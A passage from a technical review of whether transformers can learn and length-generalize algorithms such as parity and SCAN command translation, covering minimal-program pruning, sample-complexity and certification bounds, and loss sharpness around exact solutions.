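The same test gives favourable predictions on other tasks. Shaw and colleagues' program for adding two numbers still works at any length after they prune it on numbers of at most three digits, and the minimal version of their command-translation program solves its test sets. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* excluded the sum-and-modulo solution to parity on intuitive grounds, and minimality gives a reason for excluding it. That program needs new rules for larger totals, so it is not minimal for any finite training length.

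The theorems do not explain the failure of Sequential (Absolute). None of its seven rules uses the position index, and all of them fire on short strings. The compiled MLP weights are therefore a strict coordinate-wise local minimum, as they are for Sequential (Relative), and they work as well at position 30 as at position 3. The prediction of failure is based on the missing position codes, which the theorems do not cover. The trained MLP was also much larger than the compiled one and was trained with squared error and no listed weight penalty. It fit the data with other weights, which did not work at new positions.

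### Minima along each axis

A coordinate-wise minimum can also not be a local minimum. The function x² + y² − 3xy equals x² along the x-axis and y² along the y-axis, so the origin is a minimum along both. Along the diagonal x = y, however, the function equals −x² and decreases in both directions from the origin. Gradient descent can follow such a diagonal because it changes all weights at once.

The parity rule has a diagonal of this kind. Suppose we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 0.9 and divide its outgoing weights by 0.9. When the rule fires, the unit's value is 0.9 and the output weights restore the full update. Otherwise the value is still 0. The MLP's outputs stay the same on every exact one-hot input, but the penalty on this unit falls from 9α to about 8.5α. The compiled weights are therefore not a local minimum of L, even though the rule set is minimal. The drift is harmless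 here because the network still runs the same program.

The training data leave the program underdetermined when a condition is superfluous, meaning that no training input breaks that condition alone. Suppose this is true of the condition `done` = 0. Lowering its weight from 1 to 1 − e while raising the bias from −3 to −3 + e leaves every training output unchanged and reduces the penalty by 2αe. At e = 1, the weight is 0 and the bias is −2, which is exactly how the compiler would encode the rule without the condition. The network then gives wrong outputs on inputs that break only this condition. Moving one weight at a time does not reveal this problem.

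Shaw and colleagues leave the attention heads, the embeddings and end-to-end training to future work. Even in the setting they cover, training from random weights may not reach the known solution, although that solution is a minimum.

### How many examples a narrow teacher needs

Another line of theory removes the problem of search by assuming a learner that can try any number of weight settings. One such learner, called Guess & Check, repeatedly draws all the weights of a network at random until the network fits every training example. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many examples it takes before a network found this way is usually right on new inputs.

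The answer depends on a *narrow teacher*, a small network that already computes the correct answers. The network being trained, called the student, is larger. Let p be the probability that a random draw of the student's weights computes the same function as the teacher. Guess & Check needs about 1/p draws to come across such a student, so in effect it picks from a list of about 1/p candidates. Standard learning theory says that the number of examples needed to pick well from a list grows with the logarithm of its length. With N independent examples, the student's error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

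N ≥ (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

Simple functions have a large p because a large network can compute them in many ways. To imitate the teacher, the student has to copy the teacher's weights and cut the connections through which its other units could interfere. Its remaining weights can take any value. If M weights have to take particular values and each has Q possible values, p is at least Q^(−M).

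Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, apply this argument to transformers, with C-RASP programs as teachers. C-RASP is a variant of RASP built on counting. Its programs count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with logical operations. Checking whether parentheses balance takes a few lines:

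```
opened(i) = number of "(" up to position i
closed(i) = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i)    = closed(i) > opened(i)
accept(i) = no bad position up to i, and opened(i) = closed(i)
```

A program with m variables fits into a transformer with vectors of 2m + c numbers, where c is a constant. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to L·d for a student with L layers and vectors of d numbers. An estimate based on counting all the student's weights would grow in proportion to L·d².

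For balanced parentheses, they count seven operations and nine variables. A student with eight layers, one attention head per layer, vectors of 512 numbers and 256 possible values per weight has roughly 12.6 million weights. With c set to zero, which favours the bound, their formula fixes about 351,000 of them. Under the bound, an error below 1% with 95% confidence then requires about 195 million examples. The bound is therefore mainly useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows, and it covers only test strings from the same distribution as the training strings.

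Guess & Check is not gradient descent, and nobody could run it at this size because, by the same formula, it could take about 10^845,000 draws to find a suitable student. The bound shows that the data are sufficient for a learner with unlimited search. It does not show that gradient descent will succeed, but if gradient descent fails with that much data, a lack of data alone cannot explain the failure.

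Evidence is mixed on how closely the two learners agree. Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments in which randomly drawn networks generalized as well as trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that Guess & Check generalizes worse as networks get wider, in a setting where gradient descent does better, but improves as they get deeper. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) finds that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

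### How long the examples have to be

For length generalization, the length of the training strings matters as well as their number. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study transformers with fixed numerical precision and no position codes. They show that for any such teacher and student, there is a length C such that if the two agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings. As such a network reads a string, it can only pass through a limited chain of states without returning to an earlier one, and strings of length C are long enough to reach the end of the chain.

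Random strings of exactly that length rarely get so far. With an alphabet of two letters and C = 20, the guarantee requires about a million times as many strings at length 20 as it would if every string reached the end, but less than twice as many at length 40. So a few long strings can be more useful than a very large number of short ones.

Henry and colleagues tested this on transformers trained with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer, using tasks such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet had occurred. Tasks with larger teachers needed more and longer training strings, and using longer strings often greatly reduced the number needed. The student's size mattered less than the bound suggests. The experiments kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, so they test what the data determine once a transformer fits them. They provide little evidence about how often the optimizer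 fails to fit the data.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. This result assumes a learner that sees every string up to some length and searches perfectly. Two short programs can agree on all strings up to an enormous length and differ on longer ones. If programs may only add counts and never subtract them, strings of exponential length are sufficient and sometimes necessary.

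*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a restricted form of parity, which accepts a string if its number of ones is even and at most 2k. A C-RASP program can list the allowed totals (0, 2, 4, ..., 2k), so its size grows with k. The paper's bound on the number of training strings is exponential in program size, and hence in k. A program that only checks whether a string has more than k ones grows in size with log k, so the bound for that task is polynomial in k. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly to longer strings on this counting task but failed on restricted parity at moderate k.

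Sum + Modulo likewise needs a separate rule for each odd total. The exponential bound may help explain why ALTA's end-to-end networks lost accuracy on longer strings even when the number of ones had appeared in training. But the bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the networks needed more data.

### Certifying a network from its answers

The bounds for Guess & Check allow a small error rate. Showing that a network computes exactly the intended function is much harder. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, define a *certificate* as a set of inputs and correct outputs that fits the target function and no other function the architecture can compute. They ask how large the smallest certificate is.

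For some functions, the size of the certificate grows only polynomially with the input length n. But if the last layer gets one more attention head and each position's vector gets six more numbers, every function that the original architecture could compute needs a certificate of up to 2ⁿ examples, which is the number of possible n-bit inputs.

The proof uses the extra parts to build networks that are wrong only on a small block of inputs, those in which t chosen bits match a fixed pattern, such as 0110 for four bits. Four of the added numbers record whether each position is outside the chosen bits, matches the pattern or breaks it. The new head gives these cases scores of 0, 1 and 2, and attends only to the positions with the highest score. It therefore returns 0 from the mismatches if any chosen bit breaks the pattern, and 1 if all of them match. The other two added numbers carry this result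 to the output, where a 1 overrides the network's answer.

Each of the 2ᵗ patterns gives a network that is correct everywhere outside its own block. The blocks do not overlap, so one example can rule out at most one of these networks, and a certificate needs at least 2ᵗ examples. If we allow a polynomial number of mistakes, the certificate is still exponentially large. Allowing a fixed error rate, such as 1%, reduces it to polynomial size, but 1% of 2ⁿ inputs is an exponential number of mistakes.

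This is consistent with the theorem about minimal rule sets, which considers only small changes to single weights around the compiled solution. A certificate has to exclude every other function the architecture can compute, however far its weights are from that solution. The narrow-teacher bound is also consistent with this, because it allows some bad networks to fit the data as long as random draws rarely produce them. The practical question is whether ordinary training produces such networks.

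Back de Luca and Fountoulakis investigated this with binary addition. Each network received two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and had to accept the sum only if it was correct. They trained 150 four-layer transformers at each of three bit lengths, with supervision on the correct sum bits, the column sums and the carries. Every network had to pass a training check and a validation check without error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, and included the correct sum for each pair and every version of that sum with one bit flipped. They then tested the networks on a set built from new pairs.

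| Bits per number | Test examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks made a mistake on the same example. Ten well-chosen examples would expose them all, but a random sample would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, to have a 95% chance of exposing them all. The random sample must be this large because one network failed on only one example, which the sample has to include.

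These results show that a network can pass extensive checks without being exact, but they are weaker evidence that training produces networks like those in the proof. The ten faulty networks together made only 72 errors on more than three million examples, so we would expect little or no overlap by chance. Most networks made no test errors, even at 12 bits.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that access to intermediate computations could make errors easier to find. For a known solution, this access can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. If the attention heads of Sequential (Relative) are already compiled, one only has to check the trained MLP on the 12 combinations of values that can occur in a run, plus a fixed case at START. If the MLP makes the right update in every case, and does so precisely enough that errors do not build up from layer to layer, the network computes parity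 correctly for every string it has enough layers to process.

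## A command-translation task whose known solution needs hundreds of layers

Two of the three ALTA programs for parity had parts that longer strings need but the short training strings never use. By contrast, the training data for SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions, use every part of the known solution that the test commands require. Yet networks trained only on answers get nearly all of the test commands wrong.

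### The task and its hard splits

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A small grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions drawn from six kinds. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. "Jump opposite left" adds a second left turn before the jump, and "jump around left" repeats LTURN JUMP four times. The words "and" and "after" join two phrases, and "after" puts the second phrase's actions first.

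The length split trains on all 16,990 commands that take at most 22 actions and tests on the other 3,920, which take 24 to 48. The test commands contain no new words, and the longest commands in both sets have nine words. But "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so phrases of this form with "jump", "walk", "run" or "look" never occur in training.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, devised a second kind of hard split, based on *maximum compound divergence* (MCD). They record which of SCAN's 38 generating rules produced each example, and in what combinations. They then choose training and test sets in which the individual rules are about equally common but the combinations, or compounds, differ as much as possible. The measure is

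compound divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ and qₖ are the weighted shares of compound k in the training and test sets. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, the sum depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. A compound with a 1% share of the test set adds 0.01 to the sum if it has the same share in training, about 0.008 if its training share is ten times smaller, and nothing if it is absent from training.

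The divergence is about 0.05 for a random split, 0.44 for a length split and 0.74 for the three MCD splits. Each split has roughly 8,000 training and 1,000 test commands. Keysers and colleagues trained a transformer on this amount of data, and it scored 100% on the random split and 1.1% on the MCD splits, so the number of examples does not explain the difficulty.

### A parser made of attention heads and rules

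Shaw and colleagues' ALTA program for SCAN first parses the command and then produces the actions by walking through the parse tree. Both phases need working memory that grows with the command, but a transformer has a fixed-size vector at each position, so the program adds extra "memory" tokens to the input. Some of these tokens serve as slots in a stack that holds the phrases parsed so far, and others store the grammar rules that make up the tree. The extra tokens also provide enough positions for the output, since ALTA's network outputs all its actions at once, one per position.

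The parser is of a standard type called *shift-reduce*. Every position keeps its own copy of several pointers, which mark the next unread word, the next free slot in the tree, and the top of the stack. In each layer, four attention heads fetch the unread word and the top three stack symbols, and the MLP checks whether these match a grammar rule. If they do, the network *reduces*: it replaces the matched symbols with a single symbol, NT, which stands for a parsed phrase, and stores the rule in the tree. If they do not, it *shifts* the next word onto the stack. "Jump twice" takes four such steps:

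| Step | Stack | Parse tree | Unread words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | jump, twice |
| Shift | jump | empty | twice |
| Reduce | NT | NT → jump | twice |
| Shift | NT, twice | NT → jump | none |
| Reduce | NT | NT → jump; NT → NT twice | none |

Before the last step, the stack pointer marks the third slot as free. The rule NT → NT twice covers two symbols, so the position two slots back writes NT, and the pointer moves back by one. The word "twice" remains in the second slot, but the pointer now marks that slot as free. No words are left and no rule applies, so the parse is complete. The second phase starts from the last rule, which produces its phrase's actions twice. The rule for "jump" supplies the action, so the output is JUMP JUMP.

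The program's variables can take more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but its transition rules compile to fewer than 2,000 MLP units. The network has 13 attention heads per layer and gets every SCAN command right. It needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples, and probably uses few of them for parsing. If every grammar rule uses up at least one word, as both rules in the trace do, a nine-word command takes at most 18 shifts and reductions. Nearly all the remaining layers would walk the tree and write up to 48 actions. Shaw and colleagues say that a program with fewer layers probably exists.

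They then pruned the program on each training set, as they had for parity. The pruned versions still score 100% on the length split and all three MCD splits. The trace suggests this is because the rule for "twice" applies to any parsed phrase, however long its translation, and a rule for "thrice" can work the same way. Training commands with "jump left thrice" and "jump around left" then use the rules needed for "jump around left thrice".

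By this test the training data suffice, but the test is lenient. As on parity, the pruning ignores superfluous conditions, and a program this large can contain more of them. The test also takes the program's variables as given. A network trained on answers has to learn its own variables, and it may fit the same commands with a different function.

### Training with up to 256 encoder layers

Shaw and colleagues tested whether deep networks would use their depth. They trained encoder-decoder transformers, in which an encoder stack reads the command and a decoder stack writes the actions one at a time. Each network had between 2 and 256 encoder layers and the same number of decoder layers, so the largest had 512 in total, as many as the program. The layers had either shared or separate weights, and the encoder used either relative or absolute position codes. Memory limits restricted the networks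 with separate weights to 64 layers per stack.

All the networks fit their training sets, even those with two layers per stack. Across 96 combinations of network and split, test accuracy ranged from 1% to 13%. The table shows the networks with shared weights and relative positions. Networks with shared weights are the closest to the ALTA program's repeated step.

| Layers per stack | Length | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 |
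|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 6 | 10% | 3% | 13% | 12% |
| 16 | 9% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| 32 | 7% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 64 | 7% | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| 128 | 7% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| 256 | 5% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Accuracy tends to fall as depth increases. The networks with separate weights show the same decline, except on the length split with relative positions, where accuracy stays around 10%. Shaw and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ontanon and colleagues (2022), who found that adding shared layers helped somewhat on the length split, but they tested at most six layers.

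Two layers per stack are enough to fit the training data. Shaw and colleagues speculate that training is biased toward such shallow solutions and therefore does not find the sequential one. They suggest the same explanation for parity.

The depth comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because layer counts are not directly comparable between the trained networks and the program. ALTA's network must do all its work in a single pass. A decoder runs through its layers again for every action it writes, using the actions already written. Even a two-layer decoder makes 22 passes for a 22-action answer. An encoder-decoder might therefore carry out a general algorithm in far fewer than 512 layers. If so, the lack of a benefit from extra layers would be little evidence of a bias against deep solutions.

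The trained networks were also too small to hold the compiled weights. They had eight attention heads per layer instead of 13, MLPs with 512 hidden units, and vectors of 128 numbers. ALTA's parser stores a position index and six pointers, each one-hot with one coordinate per position. An answer of 48 actions requires at least 48 positions, so these seven variables alone need at least 336 coordinates. Training might find a more compact encoding, but Shaw and colleagues did not construct one at this size, so a limit of the architecture remains a possible cause.

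The low scores also fit other explanations. If training favors solutions that match the training commands without parsing them, extra layers would be useless, whether or not training avoids depth itself. Examining which layers of a deep network contribute to its output could reveal such a preference, but the SCAN results include only accuracies. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and the listed settings include no weight decay, a technique that can affect which solution training reaches.

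The most informative missing experiment is trace supervision on SCAN, since Shaw and colleagues ran it only on parity. It would show whether an MLP can learn the shift and reduce steps from the traces of the training commands. If it could, and the finished network then solved the test commands, the training data would be enough to learn the steps, and the difficulty would be finding them from answers alone.

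### Larger models, other learners and other data

Making the model larger does not solve these splits. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, a family of language models pretrained on large amounts of English text, on SCAN. Accuracy on the length split fell from 14.4% with the base model to 2.0% with the 11-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on the MCD splits fell from 15.4% to 9.1%. Pretraining did help with new words. On the *add-jump* split, where "jump" appears only by itself in training, the base model scored 99.5%, while a small T5 model without pretraining scored 1.4%. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar internal vectors, which makes it easier to substitute "jump" for "walk" but does not help the model build longer commands from familiar parts.

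Some of the failure on long commands comes from stopping too early. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time. When they gave their best network for the length split the number of actions to write, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, it got only 22.8% of the 48-action commands right, compared with about 96% of the 24-action commands.

A learner with more built-in structure can solve both kinds of split. Furrer and colleagues report that LANE, a system by Liu and colleagues, scores 100% on each. One of its modules finds expressions with variables in the command, and the other translates these expressions and fills in the variables from a memory. LANE is trained with reinforcement learning on a curriculum, without the extra grammars that some other successful systems need. Its designers supplied the division into expressions and variables,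 but LANE had to learn the translations. It is therefore stronger evidence than the pruned program that the data suffice.

Recent transformers with high scores on the length split have also had help beyond ordinary training on SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, which trains on randomly generated grammars and receives a library of SCAN's patterns. It is nearly perfect on every SCAN split in the reported tests, which include length but not the MCD splits. The transformers trained directly on SCAN for comparison failed to generalize across length. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), a transformer with special slots for recurring phrase patterns reached 47.8% on the easier add-jump split.

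Changing the training data is another option. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue that failures attributed to the transformer in earlier tests came from a lack of variety in the data. By type diversity they mean the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given kind. "A cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases built the same way, while "a cat on a mat" is built differently. They varied this diversity in language datasets and in more than 100 versions of SCAN, and found that it correlates with generalization to new structures as much as with generalization to new words. This is compatible with the result for the pruned program, since a training set can use every rule and still contain too little variety to steer training toward those rules.

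### When training settles on a solution

The timing of weight decay can also determine which solution training reaches. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages solutions that rely on many large weights. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) studied its timing on a task with 16 symbols and eight fixed permutations of them. The input gives a symbol and two permutations, and the network must apply the permutations to the symbol one after the other. Training covers 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of permutations. A network can memorize a separate table for each pair, which fails on the other 19, or learn the eight permutations and how to combine them.

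Ali trained two-layer transformers for 20,000 steps. They got 15% of the unseen pairs right without weight decay and 91% with constant weight decay. Applying weight decay at four times the strength only during steps 5,000 to 10,000 gave 93%, but applying the same decay only during the first 5,000 steps gave 15%. In four-layer networks, accuracy was about 50% with the best-timed periods of weight decay and 15% with constant weight decay. Two layers were enough for the general solution, and extra layers made it harder to reach on this task.

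Ali concludes that weight decay has no effect at the start, because neither solution has formed yet. The evidence is that accuracy rose from 15% to 93% when the 5,000-step window started at step 400 instead of step 0. But the window also ended 400 steps later, so the decisive steps could be at either end. The theorem offered as an explanation covers only windows that close before roughly step 500. The experiments show that timing matters, but not that training settles on a solution in the first few hundred steps.

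On SCAN, the timing of weight decay made no such difference. Ali trained a two-layer transformer with vectors of 32 numbers on the add-jump split for 12,000 steps, either with no weight decay or with weight decay early, midway, or throughout training. None of the four schedules produced a fully correct test sequence, and between 49% and 57% of individual output tokens were right. Ali infers that this network cannot reach the compositional solution by training. The network may also be too small to express such a solution. Setting the weights by hand to solve the task at that size would show that it is large enough.

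## An exact two-layer solution to parity and the steepness of the loss around it

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it computes parity correctly for strings of any length, using only two layers and nine-dimensional vectors. They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings, and none of them learned parity.

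### Looking up the answer by position

ALTA's Sum + Modulo program counts the ones in the string and looks up that count in a list of rules. Chiang and Cholak's network instead uses the positions of the string as its lookup table. If the string has k ones, the network marks position k and checks whether that position is odd or even.

The input begins with an extra token, CLS, at position 0, where the network's answer is read. Let n be the number of tokens including CLS. The vector at position i starts with five numbers. Three record whether the token is 0, 1 or CLS, and the other two, i/n and cos(iπ), encode the position. The cosine is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

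In the first layer, all query and key weights are zero, so every position gets an equal share of attention, 1/n. Averaging the indicators for 1 and for CLS gives k/n and 1/n, which the head writes into every position's vector. The MLP then computes, at each position i:

```
h1   = max(0, k - i - 1) / n
h2   = max(0, k - i) / n
h3   = max(0, k - i + 1) / n
mark = h1 - 2*h2 + h3
```

At positions after k, all three units are 0. At positions before k, the terms cancel. At position k, h3 is 1/n and the other two are 0, so the mark is 1/n there and 0 everywhere else.

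The second layer has two heads, both of which read the marks from the CLS position. One gives every odd position a score of c and every even position a score of −c, where c is any positive constant, and the other does the reverse. The network subtracts the second head's average from the first. For even n, the result is

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2 tanh(c) / n²

The formula for odd n is longer, but s is again positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. The output 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability that the number of ones is odd.

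For the five-bit input 10110, n is 6 and k is 3. The table shows the computation with c = 1.

| Position | Token | i/n | cos(iπ) | Mark | Attention, first head | Attention, second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CLS | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | −1 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/6 | +1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/6 | −1 | 1/6 | 0.294 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/6 | +1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
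| 5 | 0 | 5/6 | −1 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

The first head contributes 0.294/6 and the second subtracts 0.040/6, so s is about 0.042 and the probability of "odd" is 0.511. Flipping any bit changes k to 2 or 4, which moves the mark to an even position and changes s to −0.042.

### Margin, precision and position codes

The answer is right, but the margin, the distance of s from 0, is small and shrinks with length. On a string of 999 bits, s is about ±0.0000015 and the correct answer gets a probability of 0.5000004, so the cross-entropy is almost the same as for a coin flip. Averaging makes the margin this small, because the mark has height 1/n and the two heads' attention to it differs by only about 1/n. Some shrinkage is unavoidable with fixed weights. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that in a transformer without layer normalization, changing one input symbol changes the output by at most a constant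 divided by n.

Layer normalization can restore the margin. It subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always 0 and normalization only rescales the vectors, which does not change the network's decisions. They then add a layer that sets everything except s and −s to zero. With ε = 0, normalization turns s into √(d/2) or −√(d/2), where d is the length of the vector. For the 18 numbers used here, that is 3 or −3, however small s was. Increasing the output weight can then bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

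But practical implementations set ε above zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, this last step turns an s of 0.0000015 into about 0.0005 instead of 3, so the margin still shrinks toward zero as strings get longer.

Chiang and Cholak do not say how many bits of precision the network needs, but their formulas allow a rough estimate. The second layer adds up rounding errors in the marks from all n positions. In the worst case, these errors stay below the signal only if each is smaller than 1/n². For n = 1,000, this takes about 20 binary digits after the point, so 16-bit numbers are not precise enough, but 32-bit numbers are. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

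The position code i/n also depends on the input length n, so every code changes when the input gets longer. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer construction, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) does so with four layers. Neither construction uses layer normalization. The four-layer construction also works when each position attends only to earlier positions, and its codes stay small enough for practical input lengths.

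### Training the same architecture

For training, Chiang and Cholak used vectors of 16 numbers, MLPs with 64 hidden units, layer normalization with ε = 10⁻⁵ and the Adam optimizer. They also tried many other settings, without success. The network was probably just wide enough for the known solution, because no later step uses the indicator for the token 0, and removing it and its negative reduces the 18 numbers to 16.

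To see why training might miss the solution, they started from the hand-set weights and varied only the one that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss oscillated rapidly on both sides of that value because the MLP puts the mark at position vk when the weight is v. For a string with 50 ones, raising v by 2% moves the mark from position 50 to position 51 and reverses the answer, and raising it by 4% makes the answer right again. At 1%, the mark splits equally between positions 50 and 51, and the two halves cancel. The weight can therefore be off by only about 1/(2k), and a gradient measured a short distance away gives little indication of the correct value.

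This plot shows the loss along a single weight of a single solution. Another solution to parity could have gentler surroundings.

### Why every solution is steep on long inputs

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that no solution of fixed size avoids this steepness as inputs lengthen. The proof uses *average sensitivity*, the number of bits that change a function's output when flipped one at a time, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, it grows like √n, because a flip matters only when the string is nearly balanced. For FIRST, which returns the first bit, it is 1.

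Average sensitivity also explains why Chiang and Cholak needed a second layer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that a one-layer transformer of fixed size has average sensitivity at most √n times a power of log n, which is too low for parity. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) points out that one attention head is enough if the MLP can grow with n, which is how Sum + Modulo computes parity in one layer.

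With more layers, the argument turns to amplification. Attention spreads over n positions, so a single bit normally has an influence of about 1/n. To let every bit reverse the answer, the network must amplify small differences, either with large weights or by having layer normalization divide by a very small standard deviation. Hahn and Rofin call the second kind of amplification *blowup* and prove that

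C · average(blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n

Here H is the number of heads per layer and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly like √n, so with fixed weights, blowup must increase with length. The bound requires no such increase for majority and FIRST.

Blowup is fragile because it requires vectors whose entries are almost equal. In a space with many dimensions, a small random change to the bias just before the normalization is very unlikely to leave them that way. As the entries spread out, their standard deviation rises, the amplification drops, and the network computes a less sensitive function, which must disagree with parity on many strings.

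The theorem measures this as *sharpness*. Let T(x; θ) be the output for string x with weights θ, and let Δ be a random change of length ρ to the weights:

sharpness(ρ, n) = average over x and Δ of (T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ))²

If outputs are +1 or −1 and the vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as the network has layers (d > 12L), then

lim(ρ→0) lim inf(n→∞) sharpness(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf(n→∞) (average sensitivity)/n − L · exp(−Ω(d))

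The last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider, so for parity the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every input.

The theorem predicts that any fixed change to the weights, however small, will cause a large error once strings are long enough, but it does not specify how long. It covers only networks without causal masking, leaves out changes to the position codes, and describes the loss around a solution rather than the path training takes. It also places no constraint on Chiang and Cholak's network without layer normalization, because that network's outputs differ by less and less as n grows.

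### How steep the trained solutions are

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers with vectors of 128 numbers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Each network saw only one length, and they did ten runs per length. They discarded runs that did not converge, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights of the remaining networks. The fourth function in the table, mean, is the average of the bits.

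| Function | Increase in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| Mean | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

For parity, sharpness came close to the theoretical value of 1 at about 30 bits. The slope was 28 times that for majority. In 39 converged runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped when the training loss fell to zero, then declined but stayed well above zero.

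These networks did learn parity, so Chiang and Cholak's failure depends partly on their setup. Hahn and Rofin used much wider vectors, learned position codes, and trained each network on inputs of a single length. Their results show that successful solutions are steep, but because they discarded failed runs, the results don't show how often steepness prevents success.

The theorem has a clearer consequence for length generalization, since a network trained on short strings only approximates the solution, and any remaining error in the weights eventually leads to wrong answers on longer strings. However, unseen totals and positions already account for most of the failures in ALTA's end-to-end experiments, so those failures do not require this explanation.

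Hahn and Rofin also tested whether training tends to find flatter solutions when several fit the data. They labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings at random and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The networks filled in the remaining labels, and the resulting functions were less sensitive than the original ones, more so with smaller training sets. Hahn and Rofin then trained new networks on all 1,024 strings, some with the original labels and some with the filled-in ones. The networks trained on the filled-in labels had lower sharpness.

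### Writing out the steps

The task is much less sensitive if the network writes out the running parity. For 10110, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each new value depends only on the previous one and the next input bit, so at most two bits matter at any step, whatever the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step is also bounded for any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. The theorem therefore no longer implies a steep loss in these cases.

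They trained a small encoder-decoder transformer to write these values, and its sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits. The amount of computation grows with the length of the string, as it does in the looped networks of Fan and colleagues. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, so it does not cover those networks.

A network can also learn from written steps and later solve the task without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, on Kim and Suzuki's task with k unknown bits, training in stages can move the steps into the network's layers. The network needs log₂ k layers, or ten for 1,024 bits, so its depth still grows with k.

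### The same function in other weights

Sharpness is a doubtful measure because it depends on how the weights express a function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs. In Chiang and Cholak's second layer with c = 1, for example, a query weight of 3 multiplies key weights of size 1. Weights of 300 and 0.01 would give the same attention scores, but an error of 0.001 in a key weight would then be 10% of its value instead of 0.1%.

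Dinh and colleagues argued against the view that flat minima explain why networks generalize. Generalization depends only on the function a network computes, so flatness, which can change while the function stays the same, cannot explain it by itself. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalize perfectly.

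The objection about rescaling does not undermine Hahn and Rofin's theorem, because the theorem gives a lower bound on sharpness for every set of weights that computes parity. Rescaling can make a solution sharper, but it cannot bring the sharpness below that bound in the limit of long strings. At a given length, larger weights can still delay the effect of the bound. Networks trained on parity without weight decay eventually reached lower sharpness than those trained with it, though still far above the level for less sensitive functions. The objection applies more to the measured slopes, because they were obtained by adding noise of a fixed size, which affects small weights more than large ones.

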